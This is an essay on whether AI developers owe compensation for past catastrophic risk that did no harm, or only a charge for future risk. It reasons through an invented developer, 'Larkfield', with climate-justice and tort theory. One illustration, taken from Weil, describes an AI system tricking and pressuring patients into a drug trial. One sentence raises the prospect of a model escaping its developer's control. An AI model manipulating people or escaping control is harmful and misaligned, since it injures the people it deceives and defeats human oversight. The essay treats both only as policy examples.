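# Compensation for past AI risk, or payment only for future risk: what developers owe for risks the public did not accept

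## Two answers to what AI developers owe for risks nobody agreed to

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have warned that such models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, and have kept releasing new ones. Developers and their customers capture most of the benefit, while most of the risk falls on third parties "who have no choice in the matter", as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wrote in *The limits of liability* (2024). Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about what a party owes for creating an unconsented risk, which is a chance of harm to people who have not agreed to it.

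The restorative answer is that developers must make up for the advantage they have already taken, while the forward-looking answer is that they must bear only the costs of the risks they create from now on. The philosopher Henry Shue drew this contrast in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), writing about the environmental damage rich countries had done. He defended a restorative principle and thought the better-known polluter-pays principle weaker because it is "entirely forward-looking".

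### One developer and two bills

Larkfield, an invented developer, released a model last year with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would do $1 trillion of harm on average. Both figures come from an illustration in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). No catastrophe occurred, and Larkfield made $5 billion in profit on the model. It is about to release a successor with the same chance of causing a catastrophe.

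Multiplying the chance by the harm gives an expected loss of $2 billion for each release. Last year's $2 billion is Larkfield's unpriced exposure, the expected loss that past training and deployment placed on the public and that no developer paid for. Only the risk that Larkfield added should count towards it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises the danger to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If five rivals had released similar models before Larkfield did, its 0.2 percent might shrink to almost nothing.

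Under the forward-looking answer, Larkfield owes $2 billion for the successor and nothing for last year. It could pay this through a tax, an insurance premium or liability for any harm that follows. The restorative answer adds a payment for last year, even though the danger has passed. The dispute is about this additional payment, because the case for redress is not an argument against also charging for future risk.

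If a company that had never released anything were about to release a model identical to Larkfield's successor model, it would owe the same forward-looking charge as Larkfield. Only Larkfield would also owe a restorative charge.

The date of a payment does not determine whether it compensates for past risk or addresses future risk. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. In Weil's example, a system tricks and pressures patients into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court adds $20 million for each plaintiff, for a total of $2 billion, which is the expected loss from the disaster that the deployment risked. The company pays after the harm, but the scheme is forward-looking because, in Weil's account, expected liability shapes a company's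 decisions. A law passed today cannot influence Larkfield's release last year. It might lead developers to expect similar charges later, but that reason also concerns future conduct, and it would hold even if Larkfield owed nobody anything.

### The terms, applied to Larkfield

Economists would call the $2 billion an externality, a word Faivre and Cen (2026) use in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* for uncompensated costs that an activity places on third parties and that market prices do not reflect. Internalisation means making the party that creates such a cost bear it. Shue compares this to the rule that children clean up their own mess, which teaches them, at the least, not to make messes that are more trouble than they are worth. Suppose an $800 million safeguard would halve the successor's chance of catastrophe. If Larkfield faces the full charge, it will buy the safeguard, because doing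 so cuts the charge by $1 billion. Last year, with no charge to reduce, it skipped the same safeguard. Faivre and Cen argue that real developers are in the position Larkfield was in last year, and that they do not price catastrophic risk into their decisions about release and scaling.

Restorative compensation is a payment or extra burden meant to undo a loss or an unfair advantage that past conduct produced. The most established similar idea in law is corrective justice, which concerns a wrongdoer's duty to repair the loss of the person wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts corrective justice with the economic view, on which licence fees, taxes and damages are interchangeable tools to be chosen only by how well they work. Corrective justice theorists reject this view because a tax does not hold anyone accountable for a wrong.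 If they are right, a developer cannot settle what it owes for last year's model by paying a tax on the model's successor, however large.

Even so, corrective justice is an awkward basis for the restorative answer. In its most influential form it concerns losses, and Larkfield's model caused no catastrophe. Larkfield imposed a pure risk, meaning one that never turned into harm. The case against Larkfield is most vulnerable on the question of whether a pure risk can leave anything to repair.

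Under the ordinary fault rule, Larkfield pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts traditionally apply to activities such as blasting with dynamite, it pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability would therefore raise what Larkfield might have to pay for the successor. Larkfield would still owe nothing for last year's risk, because both rules require an injury.

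### Four things that "past risk" can mean

The two answers usually agree about harm that has already occurred. Suppose Larkfield's model helped a fraudster empty somebody's bank account last spring. If the law already made Larkfield liable when it released the model, both a restorative theorist and a forward-looking one would want it to pay, the first to repair the loss and the second to keep the courts' threats credible. They disagree only if no such rule existed at the time. Harm that has already occurred also includes some easily overlooked costs. Faivre and Cen point out that the possibility of catastrophe imposes costs through fear, and through society's response to the fear, whether or not the catastrophe comes. A government that spent money on defences against Larkfield's model has therefore suffered a financial loss for which it could seek compensation.

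The two answers differ most over risk that has passed without causing harm. No future precaution can change last year's 0.2 percent risk, and nobody was injured, so a forward-looking charge cannot apply to it. If Larkfield owes anything for that risk, it must be because of what it did to people by exposing them, or what it gained by doing so.

However, a model that people still use can cause harm even after a year without accidents, and "past risk" sometimes means harm still to come from models already released. If Larkfield runs the old model on its own servers, it can repair or withdraw it, and a charge for the continuing danger gives it a reason to do so. If it published the model's weights, the mathematical parameters that let anyone run a copy, it can do neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights after release. A new charge would come too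 late to influence that release, but the harm would still be a future cost of Larkfield's activity and the victims would still have losses, so either answer can support making Larkfield pay. A proposal to set money aside for future accidents with old models therefore does not show that its backers think developers owe anything for risks they imposed in the past.

The remaining possibility is that past releases sped up a race between developers. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, reported that ChatGPT had led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to declare a "code red", and that three years later Google's Gemini model led the head of OpenAI to do the same. This is good evidence that one company's product can alarm another, but weaker evidence that the alarmed company took less care. Weil imagines a longer chain of events, in which Meta publishes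 a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and get closer to the frontier, OpenAI responds by moving faster and less cautiously, and an OpenAI system then does harm. Weil does not think a court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm.

The two answers also differ over the race, though less clearly. Under a forward-looking charge, the rival pays for its own next release, and Larkfield owes nothing for having hurried it along earlier. A restorative theorist could argue that Larkfield does owe something, but somebody would have to work out how much of the rival's haste Larkfield caused. Larkfield may also have gained nothing from that haste, since a faster rival tends to take customers away. Because there may be no advantage to take back, the claim would have to rest on the danger Larkfield helped to create.

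### Three ways of making up for the past

If Larkfield owes something for last year, it could pay the people it exposed, give up its gains, or cover a larger share of future safety costs. These remedies differ in where the money goes and how much Larkfield pays.

If developers compensated the people they exposed to the risk, they would owe the $2 billion of expected loss. Divided among roughly eight billion people, that is 25 cents each, which would not cover the cost of sending it. Such payments make more sense when a danger falls on one town or one group of workers than when it falls on everyone alive.

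Disgorgement means giving up a gain made by wronging someone, whether or not that person lost anything. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the remedy in *Sripetch v. SEC* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had sought more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, who ran fraudulent penny-stock schemes. Sripetch objected that the SEC had no evidence that investors had lost money. The Court held unanimously that the SEC needed none, because disgorgement is based on the wrongdoer's gain, whereas damages are ordinarily based on the victim's loss. The Court cited a 1936 Kentucky case in which a man ran tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and lost nothing through the tours, but the Kentucky court still made the exhibitor hand over a third of the profits.

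The cave example resembles Larkfield's situation in that someone profited and nobody suffered a measurable loss. But the test, as Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) explain in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, is interference with a legally protected interest, and the neighbour had one because he owned the rock. The justices did not have to decide whether people have a comparable legal interest in being free from a 0.2 percent chance of disaster, because Sripetch never disputed that he had violated his victims' protected interests.

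Courts would also have to decide how much to take. American courts limit this remedy to net profits that the wrongful conduct produced. If Larkfield's wrong was releasing the model at all, a court could take up to the whole $5 billion, but if it was skipping the safeguard, the gain is only the $800 million Larkfield saved. A general tax on AI wealth avoids this difficulty, but it answers a different question from what developers owe for wrongdoing. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on the stock of large AI companies, which could redistribute gains without anyone first showing that the companies had wronged somebody.

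The remaining remedy, Shue's, is a future burden that exceeds the developer's ordinary share by at least its unfair advantage. If Larkfield and the newcomer must jointly fund a $3 billion safety programme and their future risks are equal, a forward-looking rule has each of them pay $1.5 billion. If Larkfield's unfair advantage was the $800 million it saved, its share rises to at least $2.3 billion. The money goes into prevention, which suits a shared danger better than 25-cent payments do. But a restorative levy and a forward-looking levy can fund the same programme, so one can tell them apart only by how the government set the shares.

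### Why nobody can repair extinction

Repairing a harm requires somebody who suffered the loss, somebody with money, and an institution that can transfer the money to the victim. All three exist if Larkfield's successor causes $10 million of damage. Even then, money can't repair every injury, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives serious bodily harm as an example. It adds that an award of damages can still affirm the victim's right.

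The arrangement starts to fail when damages reach $1 trillion, because Larkfield's $5 billion would cover only half a cent on the dollar. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It cannot pay the damages it could cause, so the prospect of paying them does not deter it. Society could still recover from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a government or an insurer could pay for part of the repair. Weil adds that a large enough disaster might leave no functioning legal system to award damages. Human extinction would also leave nobody to claim or pay them.

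A developer that pays only when harm occurs will never pay for a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Payment for that risk is possible only before anyone knows the outcome or after the danger has passed. Defenders of a forward-looking charge would collect it before the outcome is known, while defenders of restorative compensation would also collect it after a lucky escape. The fact that extinction cannot be repaired is a strong reason to charge for the risk itself. It does not show that Larkfield still owes for last year, because a charge on the successor would address the same concern from now on.

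### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether Larkfield owes anything for a risk that did no harm is a moral question. Economic models can predict how a charge would change what developers do next, but a charge can create good incentives without being owed. Estimates of probability and damage can help set the amount once there is a reason to pay. Surveys and experiments show what people consider fair, and so whether they would see a scheme as legitimate, though people can be wrong about fairness. Past compensation schemes show which losses governments and companies have paid for and what proof they required, while current lawsuits and bills show what claimants and legislators want now. It is easy to read too much into any of this evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, who for most risks assigned primary responsibility to developers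 of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. This finding concerns who should prevent harm, so a developer could accept it and still deny owing anyone for a risk that did no harm.

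## Moral argument: fairness and the polluter-pays principle

Making children clean up their own mess discourages future messes, but this deterrent effect cannot show that anyone owes anything for a mess already made. Shue therefore adds an argument from fairness, which he considers at least as important.

People who make a mess usually gain something by it. If others have to clean it up, they bear a burden they never agreed to. The mess-makers end up better off and the others worse off, an inequality the mess-makers created on their own. Shue concludes that the losing side may reverse this inequality by demanding that the mess-makers carry extra future burdens, "unequal at least to the extent of the unfair advantage previously taken". Smaller burdens would still leave the mess-makers ahead.

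Those who owe something because of their past conduct owe a larger share of future work. Shue argued that rich countries should pay more than an equal share towards protecting the ozone layer and the climate, because they had done most of the damage and kept most of the gains from industry. Poor countries would benefit by paying less towards something they also need, rather than by receiving direct payments. In the same way, Larkfield could settle its debt by paying more than the newcomer towards their joint safety programme.

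The argument does not depend on proof of carelessness, because the complaint is about who bears the harm, but it does require that someone has been harmed. When Shue wrote, industry had already thinned the ozone layer and started to warm the planet. Frontier AI has caused no comparable damage, so his argument covers catastrophic AI risk only if exposure to danger is itself a harm, which philosophers dispute.

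### The polluter-pays principle began as a rule about subsidies

Shue describes the polluter-pays principle as requiring polluters to build all future costs of pollution into their prices. A country that has burned coal for two centuries then pays the same for its next tonne of carbon as a country that has just started. Shue calls the principle "considerably weaker" than his own because the older polluter keeps everything it gained before the charge began.

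The original principle, which first appeared internationally in the OECD's *Recommendation on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), was weaker still. Members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, agreed that polluters should bear the cost of the prevention and control measures that public authorities decided on. If a government ordered steelworks to fit filters, the steelworks would buy them, and the government would not give subsidies that seriously distorted trade. According to the OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002), a polluter could comply with this version without paying anything to anyone. Some people inferred that a steelworks that met the standards owed neither tax nor compensation for the smoke the standards still allowed.

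Shue cites a later version of the principle, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974), which deals largely with exceptions. Governments should not normally help polluters with subsidies or tax breaks, but they could temporarily support plants in severe difficulty or fund experiments with new pollution-control technology. A similar rule for AI would stop governments from paying for Larkfield's routine safety testing but let them fund research on new safeguards. Larkfield would owe nothing for any risk that remained once it had met official standards, and nothing at all if there were no standards.

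The OECD's *Recommendation concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989) is closer to the AI case because it deals with accidents that may never happen. Under the Recommendation, operators of hazardous installations, such as chemical plants, should pay for reasonable safety measures that the authorities require in advance, and governments may charge dangerous plants special fees to fund inspections and emergency plans. A plant that has never had an accident therefore still pays for precautions, but not for the danger that remains after them. The measures that operators must fund do not include compensation for victims' economic losses, although countries may deal with such costs under their own laws. Operators may also pool their risks through insurance or a compensation fund.

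The polluter-pays principle expanded in the 1990s to cover damage more fully. In 1991 OECD members called for polluters' prices to reflect the cost of damage as well as of prevention and control, and in 1992 the Rio Declaration endorsed the idea that the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution. A 1999 Belgian law on protecting the sea made polluters pay to repair any damage they caused. But the OECD found in 2002 that no binding international instrument gave this broader principle a clear and precise basis.

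Shue's contrast still holds, because the later versions of the principle cover more kinds of cost but do not reach back to earlier conduct. An oil company pays for a spill after the event, but it knew about its liability when it chose its tankers, so the payment is part of the price of its current business. Shue would also charge polluters for what they did before anyone set a price. His description of the principle already allowed for the broader versions, since it has polluters cover all future costs, which goes further than the 1974 text he cites.

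The two principles also have different purposes. The European Commission let governments decide who counts as the polluter, and the OECD notes that they would choose based on efficiency or administrative convenience, not equity. It also cites economists who think the most efficient solution can sometimes be for a victim to pay the polluter, which is the reverse of what Shue means by fairness.

Not everyone uses the term "polluter pays" as the OECD does. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), the political theorist Simon Caney applies the principle to past, present and future pollution, and so counts Shue as a defender of it. Climate superfund laws, which charge fossil fuel companies for past emissions, are polluter-pays laws in this sense. A politician who wants AI developers to pay "like polluters" could therefore mean compensation for past risk or payment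 only for future risk, depending on when the charge would start.

### Other people gained too

Defenders of the rich countries reply that poor countries also gained from industrialisation, for example through new medicines. Shue answers that poor countries mostly paid for what they received, and often went deep into debt to do so. Benefits they paid for do not compensate them for the environmental damage.

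In *Global Warming and Social Justice*, the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein (2008) make a stronger version of the objection. They accept that people who wrongfully harm others owe a remedy, and they favour an international agreement to cut emissions, but they deny that the United States owes the world compensation. They argue that anyone who counts the costs of American industry must also count its benefits, including technologies that the rest of the world went on to use. Judging whether India is worse off would require knowing what it would be like if Americans had emitted only 10 or 20 percent as much. It would be an entirely different country, so the calculation may be impossible.

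Shue's answer does not fully meet this objection, because people who pay for a product usually still gain from it. A farmer who pays $100 for a pump that saves $500 of labour is $400 better off. The problem is greater with AI, since many people use chatbots for free. Larkfield's release imposed an expected loss of 25 cents on the average person, and anyone who used a free version to write one successful job application gained far more.

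How much of the debt remains depends on whether a benefit to one person can cancel a loss to another. If it can, Larkfield need only show that its model was worth more than $2 billion to the world. But helping one person does not usually settle a debt to another. A driver who dents one neighbour's car still owes for the dent after washing a different neighbour's car. If a quarter of the world's people used the model and all of them came out ahead, everyone else would still have borne $1.5 billion of expected loss.

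Even people who ended up better off may have a claim. The political theorist Daniel Butt, in *‘The Polluter Pays’*, imagines a factory whose fumes put a girl in hospital, so she misses a school trip on which everyone else dies. The fumes saved her life, yet the factory still owes her for the illness. Larkfield's customers differ because they benefited from the product itself, which they chose to use, and not from a coincidence. Shared benefit is therefore a fairly good reason not to compensate users, but a poor reason to refuse people who never used the model and gained nothing from it.

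### Nobody foresaw the harm

Shue argues that ignorance excuses people from punishment but not from responsibility. Nobody who built a coal-fired factory in 1800 knew it would warm the planet, so in his view it would be unfair to demand double or triple damages from the owners, but fair to make them pay for the damage. Otherwise one group could break things and expect another to clean up, like a master with servants.

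Caney doubts that this distinction helps. He asks why, if it is wrong to punish people for something they could not have known, it is all right to make them pay for it. He would charge countries and companies for excessive emissions since 1990, when ignorance stopped being an excuse, and have the most advantaged cover the cost of earlier ones. Butt accepts that early polluters may have acted innocently, but argues that if they owed compensation for the damage, refusing to pay it was itself an injustice.

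Posner and Sunstein set a stricter test, arguing that corrective justice ordinarily requires fault. Under existing legal standards, they argue, emitting greenhouse gases could not be negligent until scientists had reached a consensus and the public knew about it. Even now, a single driver or company adds almost nothing to global warming, so the consensus does not show that making any particular journey or running any particular factory is negligent.

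AI developers cannot easily plead ignorance, because several have warned of catastrophe themselves, but they have narrower defences. A developer can warn about what AI might one day do without knowing that this year's model is dangerous, and one that tested for dangerous abilities and found none has a reasonable excuse. Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, with nothing like the consensus on climate change.

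However, Posner and Sunstein also mention the economists' definition of negligence, which is a failure to take precautions that are worth their cost. Applying it requires an estimate of the risk, but not general agreement about it. Larkfield was negligent in this sense because it skipped an $800 million safeguard that would have removed $1 billion of expected loss. If the safeguard had cost $1.2 billion, Larkfield would have been right to skip it and would owe nothing under a theory based on fault. Shue would still have reason to charge it, because the public would have borne the same risk.

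However, developers who expect their own risk assessments to increase what they owe will write fewer of them or make them vaguer. Courts and legislators could reduce this problem by asking what a careful developer would have known, regardless of what the developer in question admitted. This fits Butt's view that not knowing the effects of one's actions can itself be negligent.

### The culprits are dead

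Much of the philosophical argument over climate debts is about people who died long ago. Posner and Sunstein point out that nobody can make dead wrongdoers pay, and that living Americans are not the wrongdoers. Many Americans are immigrants or the children of immigrants, and those who inherited money might have inherited just as much if their ancestors had emitted less.

Shue answers that living people are not "completely unrelated" to earlier generations. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medicine, food and schooling than a child born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Butt adds that a nation which refuses to repair an injustice commits a new one for as long as it refuses. People who join the nation in the meantime share responsibility for the refusal, even if nobody who caused the original damage is still alive.

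Caney thinks it unfair to treat a nation as one long-lived polluter. He imagines two families: several generations ago, one sent a son to Eton and the other sent a son to an ordinary school. It would be bizarre to even things up between the families by giving the Etonian's descendant a worse education today.

None of this does much to protect AI developers. The companies that released the models still exist, and Caney notes that someone who assigns responsibility to groups could charge a long-standing corporation after its original managers have gone. His concern for individuals still applies on a smaller scale, because someone who bought Larkfield shares today would help pay for last year's release. Investors accept this with ordinary lawsuits because they can allow for them in the price they pay for shares, but they cannot easily allow for a debt that no law yet recognises.

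Companies also merge, fail and sell their models. If Larkfield collapsed next year and a rival bought its technology, a government that wanted compensation would need a rule about who inherits the debt. The longer the government waits, the harder it will be to trace responsibility, as it is with past greenhouse gas emissions.

### A rival would have done the same

Larkfield might say that if it had held back, a competitor would have released a similar model. Posner and Sunstein make a related argument about climate change, which they call a "moral collective action problem". They say it is not negligent to withhold a contribution to a public good when so few others contribute that the good will not come about either way. If American factories cut their emissions and production moved abroad, the sacrifice would achieve almost nothing.

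But every competitor can say the same. Suppose six developers release equally capable models in the same month, and a terrorist who wants help needs only one of them. Together, the models create a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, which amounts to an expected loss of $2 billion. Removing any one model would not change that chance. If each developer owes only for the risk its own release added, none owes anything, although the public has borne $2 billion of risk.

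Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so Caney proposes that polluters as a group should pay for the pollution they cause as a group, each in proportion to its emissions. If the six developers split the bill equally, each would owe about $333 million. Dividing the bill fairly is harder for AI than for climate change because AI risk has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon. Governments could use computing power or revenue instead, but neither reliably measures danger. The law also does not always allow group responsibility. Caney notes that the European Union rejected it in its 2004 directive on environmental liability, which requires a link between a specific polluter and specific damage.

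The excuse also depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can use any of six models, the models' risks overlap. But if the worry is that a model will escape its developer's control, the excuse fails even on its own terms, because a rival's release adds to Larkfield's risk rather than replacing it.

Where the risks do overlap, the excuse answers a charge of negligence better than it answers Shue's argument. A safeguard on Larkfield's model achieves little if terrorists can get the same help elsewhere, so Larkfield may not have been careless to skip it. But Larkfield still earned its $5 billion from an activity that put the public at risk, just as a looter still has a stolen television even if somebody else would have taken it.

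### The government allowed it

Suppose that Larkfield broke no law. Under the strict version of the polluter-pays principle, that would be a complete defence, because polluters owe only what the authorities require of them. It does not answer Shue's argument, which depends on whether the people who bore the burden agreed to it. Most of the emissions that concerned him were legal too.

An elected government has some claim to consent to a risk on behalf of its voters, at least if it examined the risk and decided to accept it. A licence is better evidence of such a decision than the absence of a law. But no government can consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would be most of the victims of a global catastrophe.

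Blaming the government instead would not help much either. Posner and Sunstein point out that a government can pay only by taxing its citizens, who may have done nothing worse than tolerate a bad policy. If the state paid compensation for letting Larkfield release its model, taxpayers would in effect compensate themselves.

Larkfield could make a stronger complaint about fair notice by saying that, even if it knew its model was dangerous, nobody had told it how much danger it was allowed to create. Caney makes a similar objection to a proposal to charge countries for past emissions above an equal share per person, because earlier generations could not have known that this was their share. He also argues more generally that we have to say what somebody was entitled to before we can say they took too much. Shue assumes some answer to that question when he writes of an "unfair advantage".

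Depending on the answer, Larkfield's unfair advantage was only the $800 million it saved on the safeguard or as much as its whole $5 billion profit. On an intermediate view, Larkfield was entitled to release the model only if it paid for the risk. It would then have bought the safeguard and paid $1 billion for the remaining danger, so its advantage was $1.8 billion.

Shue does not settle the matter. At one point he writes that rich countries have profited by the amount their own benefits exceed what their damage cost everyone. By that formula Larkfield would have profited by $3 billion, but, oddly, it would have less to make up for if its model had been more dangerous.

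The $800 million claim is the easiest to defend, because a careful company could have worked out for itself that the safeguard was worth buying. The full $5 billion is much harder to justify if nobody had told Larkfield that it needed permission. Making Larkfield pay a larger share of a future safety programme is closer to what Shue calls responsibility, while fining it for lawful conduct looks like punishment.

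### Charging those who gained, or those who can pay

Some philosophers would charge whoever gained from a harmful activity, even if they took no part in it. Butt defends this rule alongside a duty on the polluters themselves. He draws on the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who would limit what beneficiaries owe to the amount they gained. Caney objects that charging people who polluted nothing abandons the polluter-pays principle.

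Caney adds that industrialisation changed when people met and had children, so without it different people would have been born. It therefore cannot have made anyone alive today better off than they would otherwise have been. Butt replies that we can still compare people's lives with the lives they would have had in an imagined world without the pollution, however unlikely they were to be born there. This problem hardly arises for AI, because almost everyone who has gained from frontier models was born before those models existed.

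Applied to AI, a beneficiary rule would require Larkfield's investors, business customers and chip supplier to share the bill. It would also excuse a developer that took enormous risks and lost money, which seems perverse if the aim is to compensate people for being put in danger.

Another possibility is Shue's second principle, that when several parties have to contribute to a common project, those with the most should normally contribute the most. He imagines three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, in a place where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If everyone gives a third, the poorest is left with $600, which is too little to live on. The principle does not depend on anyone having done wrong, so it avoids the disputes about ignorance, dead culprits and rivals.

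Posner and Sunstein think this makes climate policy a clumsy tool for justice. If rich countries want to help the poor, they could give money to people who are poor now and let them spend it as they like, instead of cutting emissions for future people who will probably be richer. Similarly, if the aim in AI policy is simply to make the rich pay, a general tax would do it without singling out developers.

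Caney combines the rules. He argues that those who have emitted more than their fair quota since 1990 must compensate others. The most advantaged must deal with the emissions this does not cover, such as those of people who have died, were excusably ignorant or refuse to pay. They must also build institutions that discourage future violations. An AI version would charge developers first and turn to wealthier parties when a developer had gone bankrupt or could not reasonably have known of the danger.

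The rules often agree about who should pay, but not always:

| Party | Created the risk | Gained from it | Can afford to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An equally rich newcomer | No | No | Yes |
| Larkfield's chip supplier | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| A small developer that released a dangerous model and lost money | Yes | No | No |
| A rich bank that uses no AI | No | No | Yes |

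Shue welcomed this kind of agreement. His third principle is that nobody should have to contribute while they lack the minimum for a decent life, and he observed that all three principles imply that wealthy industrial countries should initially bear the costs of global environmental problems. All the rules in the table would likewise charge Larkfield. This agreement makes it easier to choose a payer, but it doesn't support the restorative answer in particular, because a rule that ignored the past would also charge Larkfield. Comparing Larkfield with the equally rich newcomer is a better test, because a rule based on ability to pay would charge them the same amount. Only what Larkfield did or gained last year could justify charging it more.

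Butt gives a political reason for considering past conduct. Many people do not believe that rich countries must help poor ones merely because they can afford to. If those people hear only about ability to pay, they may conclude that the costs should stay where they fall. But they may still accept that a country should deal with damage it caused or profited from. Similarly, shareholders and legislators who do not think wealth alone obliges a developer to pay might accept an obligation based on its past releases.

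## Moral argument: whether risk without harm creates a debt

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, describes a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing, a surgeon who operates drunk, and an exhausted pilot who flies a full plane, and asks what follows if no one is hurt. Courts usually award nothing in such cases. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, quote several scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. One of them is Finkelstein, who writes, "In tort, there can be no damages if no one has been harmed".

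Shue's equity principle also requires a loss. Rowe (2022), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe finds it plausible that Beth wronged Adam, but asks separately whether she harmed him. Most of the eight billion people whom Larkfield exposed to risk last year were in Adam's position, since they had never heard of the model.

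### What Adam lost

Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because it makes a person's prospects worse. An essay in the student law journal *Lex Loci* (2013) discusses her example that everyone would prefer a lower chance of cancer to a higher one. Adam's prospects got worse whether or not he knew it, so this account covers him. It implies a payment equal to the expected loss, which for Larkfield's model is 25 cents per person.

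The same essay uses a reply from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The choice shows that people prefer a safer life, but failing to get what you prefer is not always a harm. Adam's prospects also recovered completely within seconds. If your shares fall at noon and recover by the close, you have lost nothing unless you had to sell at noon. People who had to act on worse prospects, for instance by paying more for life insurance, likewise lost something, but it is hard to find anything Adam has lost once he is safely home.

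Whether risk is itself a harm also depends on what probability means. On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of similar cases in which something happens, so a 0.2 percent chance of a collision means that two in a thousand drives like Beth's end in one. That is a fact about the group of drives and doesn't describe anything that happened to Adam. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that imposing risk in this sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

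A probability can also measure somebody's uncertainty. This sense suits frontier AI better, since nobody has a thousand comparable releases to count. Rowe tests it with another case, in which Beth fires a revolver at Adam. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but that chamber actually holds a blank. Her belief can't set back Adam's interests, and Rowe argues that an objective risk can't do so either. If it turned out that Larkfield's model could never have helped anyone build a weapon, the $2 billion would likewise be a payment for a mistaken estimate.

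In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou argues that a risk can harm people who do not want it, while acknowledging that most philosophers deny that exposure to risk is a harm. Zhou's view may cover Adam, because a person's wish can go unmet without their knowing. It would not cover an enthusiast who was glad that Larkfield took the risk, so the amount owed would depend on what each of eight billion people wanted.

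The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues instead that the loss is one of freedom. Imposing a risk is like setting a trap on one of several paths through a wood. A walker who takes another path is unhurt but had fewer safe paths to choose from. Beth likewise left Adam with one fewer safe place to walk, even though she missed him. Oberdiek's account therefore applies better than Finkelstein's to a danger that has passed, but less well to a global risk. A trap leaves the other paths open, whereas a chance of global catastrophe makes everything people do slightly less safe. The account also gives no obvious sum to pay, because the value of a lost option has little to do with the odds of a crash.

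Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* defends a related view about risks that people intentionally impose on others without their consent. When imposing such a risk denies the moral status of those exposed to it, it sets back their interest in dignity. Such an injury calls for recognition more than money, and a payment of 25 cents might add to the insult. It is debatable whether Larkfield's conduct counts as intentional, because the company knew about the danger but did not set out to endanger anyone.

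Fear and the cost of precautions are less controversial losses, but Adam felt no fear and paid for no precautions, so he would receive nothing. If compensation were based on these losses, a developer that hid its model's dangers would owe less than one that published a warning. These losses justify paying particular claimants, but they are a poor measure of what a developer did to the public.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not the co-author of *Negligence Without Harm*) denies that a risk is a harm at all. If he is right, Beth owes Adam no compensation, because he has suffered no loss. She may still have wronged him, as Rowe allows, and so she may deserve punishment or have to give up whatever she gained. Similarly, Larkfield would not owe the 25 cents in compensation, but it might have to give up the $800 million it saved by skipping the safeguard. As in the Kentucky cave case, its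 critics would first have to show that it infringed a right, here a right not to be exposed to danger.

### Why not let people pay and go ahead

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures a person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it without permission if they compensate that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains the question using a distinction from law. A property rule forbids anyone to take your car without your consent, while a liability rule lets anyone take it if they compensate you.

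One of Nozick's objections is that what he calls "full compensation" leaves the victim only as well off as before, so the whole benefit of the exchange goes to the person who crossed the boundary. Suppose everyone would have accepted 25 cents to let Larkfield release its model. The company's $5 billion profit was worth 62.5 cents per person, so the public could have negotiated a price between the two. If Larkfield instead pays 25 cents afterwards, it keeps the entire $3 billion surplus. Nozick calls the price people would have negotiated beforehand "market compensation", and thinks the best way to discover it is to hold the negotiation.

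Another objection is that some acts frighten people even when they know they will be compensated. If a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will be anxious all month, even if $2,000 would fully make up for the injury. You would not feel the same if he said he might take your car and compensate you for it. Compensating only the people whose arms are broken leaves out those who were afraid but unharmed. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in banning such acts outright.

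Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, worries about prohibiting things because people fear them, and quotes the economist Murray Rothbard's warning that force against "risky" activities would have virtually no limit. This concern is reasonable for AI, since people's fear of a model may not match how dangerous it is.

Nozick adds that letting people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation uses those others as means, that money may not make up for some injuries, and that the person who crosses a boundary may be unable to pay. The last point clearly applies to a judgment-proof company like Larkfield.

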